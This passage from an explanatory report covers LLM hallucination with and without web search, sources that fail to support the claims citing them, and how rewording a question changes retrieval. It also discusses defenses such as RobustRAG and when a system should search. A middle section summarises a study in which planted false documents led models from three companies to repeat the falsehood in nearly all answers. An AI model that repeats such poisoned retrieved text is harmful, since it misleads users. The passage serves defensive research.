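| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, with most of the improvement in research and medicine. The rate rose slightly with search for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus on coding. Both increases are small enough to be chance, so search brought no clear benefit in those cases. The benefit varied by subject and model, which an average doesn't show.

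On legal questions, extra reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. It hallucinated on 25.7% of claims at its highest reasoning setting without search, and on 35.6% at the default setting with search. The reasoning setting made almost no difference for Opus, whose rates were between 44.7% and 46.2%. Perhaps many of the legal questions, which include bar exam problems, require applying well-known rules more than looking up obscure ones.

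Opus's 60% rate counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, so it isn't the share of claims that were false. Without search, the model had to cite sources from memory, so the rate is probably higher than it would be for the same answers without citations. The average also counts a wrong claim in a legal answer the same as a whole faulty coding response.

The results with search come from only two models, because the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned and the open models in the test had no built-in search. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. Without search or thinking, the average hallucination rate had already fallen from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

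On legal questions, hallucination rates tended to rise with follow-up questions, because the model reads its own earlier answers along with each new question. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again later. Starting a new conversation, or checking references before the next question, may prevent some of these errors. On coding questions, the rate fell in later turns, probably because the questions became narrower.

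### Real references that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source failed to support the claim. Many claims failed on both counts because a nonexistent source can't support a claim. Subtracting the claims with wrong references from all failed claims leaves those that cite a real source but misreport it. The table shows this calculation for the research questions, as percentages of all claims checked.

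| Model | Wrong or invented reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

With search, both models gave a wrong reference for only about one claim in 15. The share of all claims that misreported a real source fell by half for Opus but hardly changed for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 still improved somewhat, because it cited far more real sources than it did without search. Among claims with a real reference, the share that the source didn't support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

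A likely reason is that the models often couldn't read what they cited. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. They would have seen at most an abstract or a short extract, and filled in the details themselves. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias, whose text is easier to open. Part of Opus's lead may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to report correctly, and researchers don't always want those sources.

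This also makes it less useful to check that each link works, which is a common safeguard. For Opus with search, about three-quarters of the remaining hallucinations cited a real source, and for GPT-5.2 nearly nine in ten did. To catch these errors, a reader has to open the source and look for the passage.

A program can do some of this work. The searches for judging ten HalluHard responses cost about $0.11, or roughly one cent per response, and the judging model cost more. Such a check can catch a false claim that a model repeats in every sample, which comparing the samples can't. SelfCheckGPT's test with a Wikipedia paragraph and the FELM test with retrieved text gave early evidence of this advantage.

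### Rewording the question

Retrieval can make answers depend more on a question's wording. If two users ask the same thing in different words, the search program may give the model different documents, and the model may then give different answers.

Ganesh and colleagues tested this by adding a Wikipedia search to their rewording experiments. Overall, the models answered more questions correctly in every version. But many questions that a model had previously got wrong in every version now had answers that varied, and a smaller number changed the other way. Questions with varying answers were much more likely than the rest to have at least two versions that retrieved different documents, so much of the new inconsistency came from the search step.

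The effect may be smaller in current systems. The search program was BM25, which matches words, so replacing "doctor" with "physician" can change its results. A program that compares meanings should be less sensitive to such changes. The models were also older open models with at most 30 billion parameters. Nobody checked that the automatic rewordings kept the original meaning.

This inconsistency can help a developer who also compares samples. An error that a model repeats every time looks like a reliable answer, but if a reworded query retrieves a different document and leads to a different answer, the developer can see the disagreement. This works only if the system runs a new search for each version of the question. If it searches once and draws ten answers from the same documents, the developer learns how consistently the model reads those documents, but not whether another search would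 have contradicted them.

### Voting over the same documents

Voting among different models has the same problem. When Mohanty and colleagues gave models from three companies the same planted false documents, agreement between the models reached 0.96 out of 1, and nearly 99% of the answers were the planted falsehood. The models' training mattered little because they all took the answer from the same text.

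This deliberate attack was an extreme case, but ordinary mistakes can have a similar effect. If five news sites copy one wrong casualty figure from the same agency report, a search will return the figure five times, and every model that reads the results will probably repeat it. In Ding's audit, models from different companies often gave the same wrong answers even without a common document, and shared search results are another source of matching errors.

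Mohanty and colleagues conclude that reading documents separately protects a system better than using models from different companies. They describe a method called RobustRAG as the more principled approach. In RobustRAG, a model answers from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. Suppose a search returns five passages, one of which gives a false date. A model that reads all five together may choose the false date if that passage is the most detailed. If it reads them one at a time, the false passage can affect only one of five answers.

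The method needs a call for each passage, and it can't answer a question that requires facts from two passages at once. It also fails if most of the passages are false. The five news sites would still outvote a single correct one, so the system would have to recognise that their reports share an origin and count them once.

### Searching only when the model seems unsure

Since search costs money and sometimes replaces right answers with wrong ones, a system might use it only for some questions. One design uses sampling to decide when to search. The model answers the question several times from memory. If the answers agree, the system returns the majority answer. If they don't, which suggests the model is unsure, the system runs a search and answers from the results.

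Suppose an answer from memory costs *a*, an answer with search costs *q*, the system draws *k* samples, and a share *f* of questions leads to a search. The combined system costs *ka* + *fq* per question, so it is cheaper than always searching only if

*ka* < (1 − *f*)*q*

With five samples and searches on 10% of questions, combining sampling with search saves money only if an answer with search costs more than about 5.6 times as much as one from memory. With two samples, the threshold is 2.2 times. The savings therefore come mainly when a search involves many pages or several rounds. A single quick lookup may well cost less than the samples used to decide whether to search.

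The larger drawback is that the system never searches when the samples agree on a wrong answer. In the financial test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, about 90% of the answers passed the consistency rule, including 60% of the errors. A system that searched only when an answer failed the rule would avoid about 90% of searches, but could correct at most 40% of the errors.

A system that searches only when its sampled answers disagree is particularly weak on facts that have changed. If every sample names Leslie Lamport's old employer, the system doesn't search, although a search would probably have found the news of his retirement. For such questions, a rule based on the question works better than one based on the answers. For example, the system could always search when someone asks about a current job, price, law or record.

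The SealQA results suggest how much such a rule could help. If GPT-4.1 had searched only on questions whose answers change, it would have answered 55 of the 254 correctly, compared with 52 with search on every question and 38 with none. It would also have needed 31% fewer searches than searching every time. DeepSeek-R1, which had a poorer search method, would have done best by searching only on the quarter of questions whose answers change fast. It would have answered 58 correctly, compared with 28 when it always searched and 57 from memory alone. These are calculations after the fact, using labels written by people. A real system would have to identify the changing facts itself.

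A system can also search when the model says "I don't know", which takes less compute because the model only has to answer once from memory. Fan and colleagues tested when models say this by asking 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items than on the obscure real ones, where they tended to guess. This is a problem for a system that searches after an abstention, because a search may well find an obscure paper but can't find an invented one. GPT-5.2 abstained on obscure items much more often with thinking than without, so a model that reasons before answering may give a better signal.

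A system can also decide after the first search whether to search again. In HalluHard's judge, a model checks after each search whether the evidence is sufficient and writes a new query if it is not. Corrective retrieval, also described by Mohanty and colleagues, uses a small evaluator to start a new search when the retrieved documents look unreliable. Neither approach depends on the model's uncertainty, so both can correct an error that the model would have repeated in every sample. But they run at least one search for every question, and the second search improves the answer only if the evaluator correctly picks which documents to reject.
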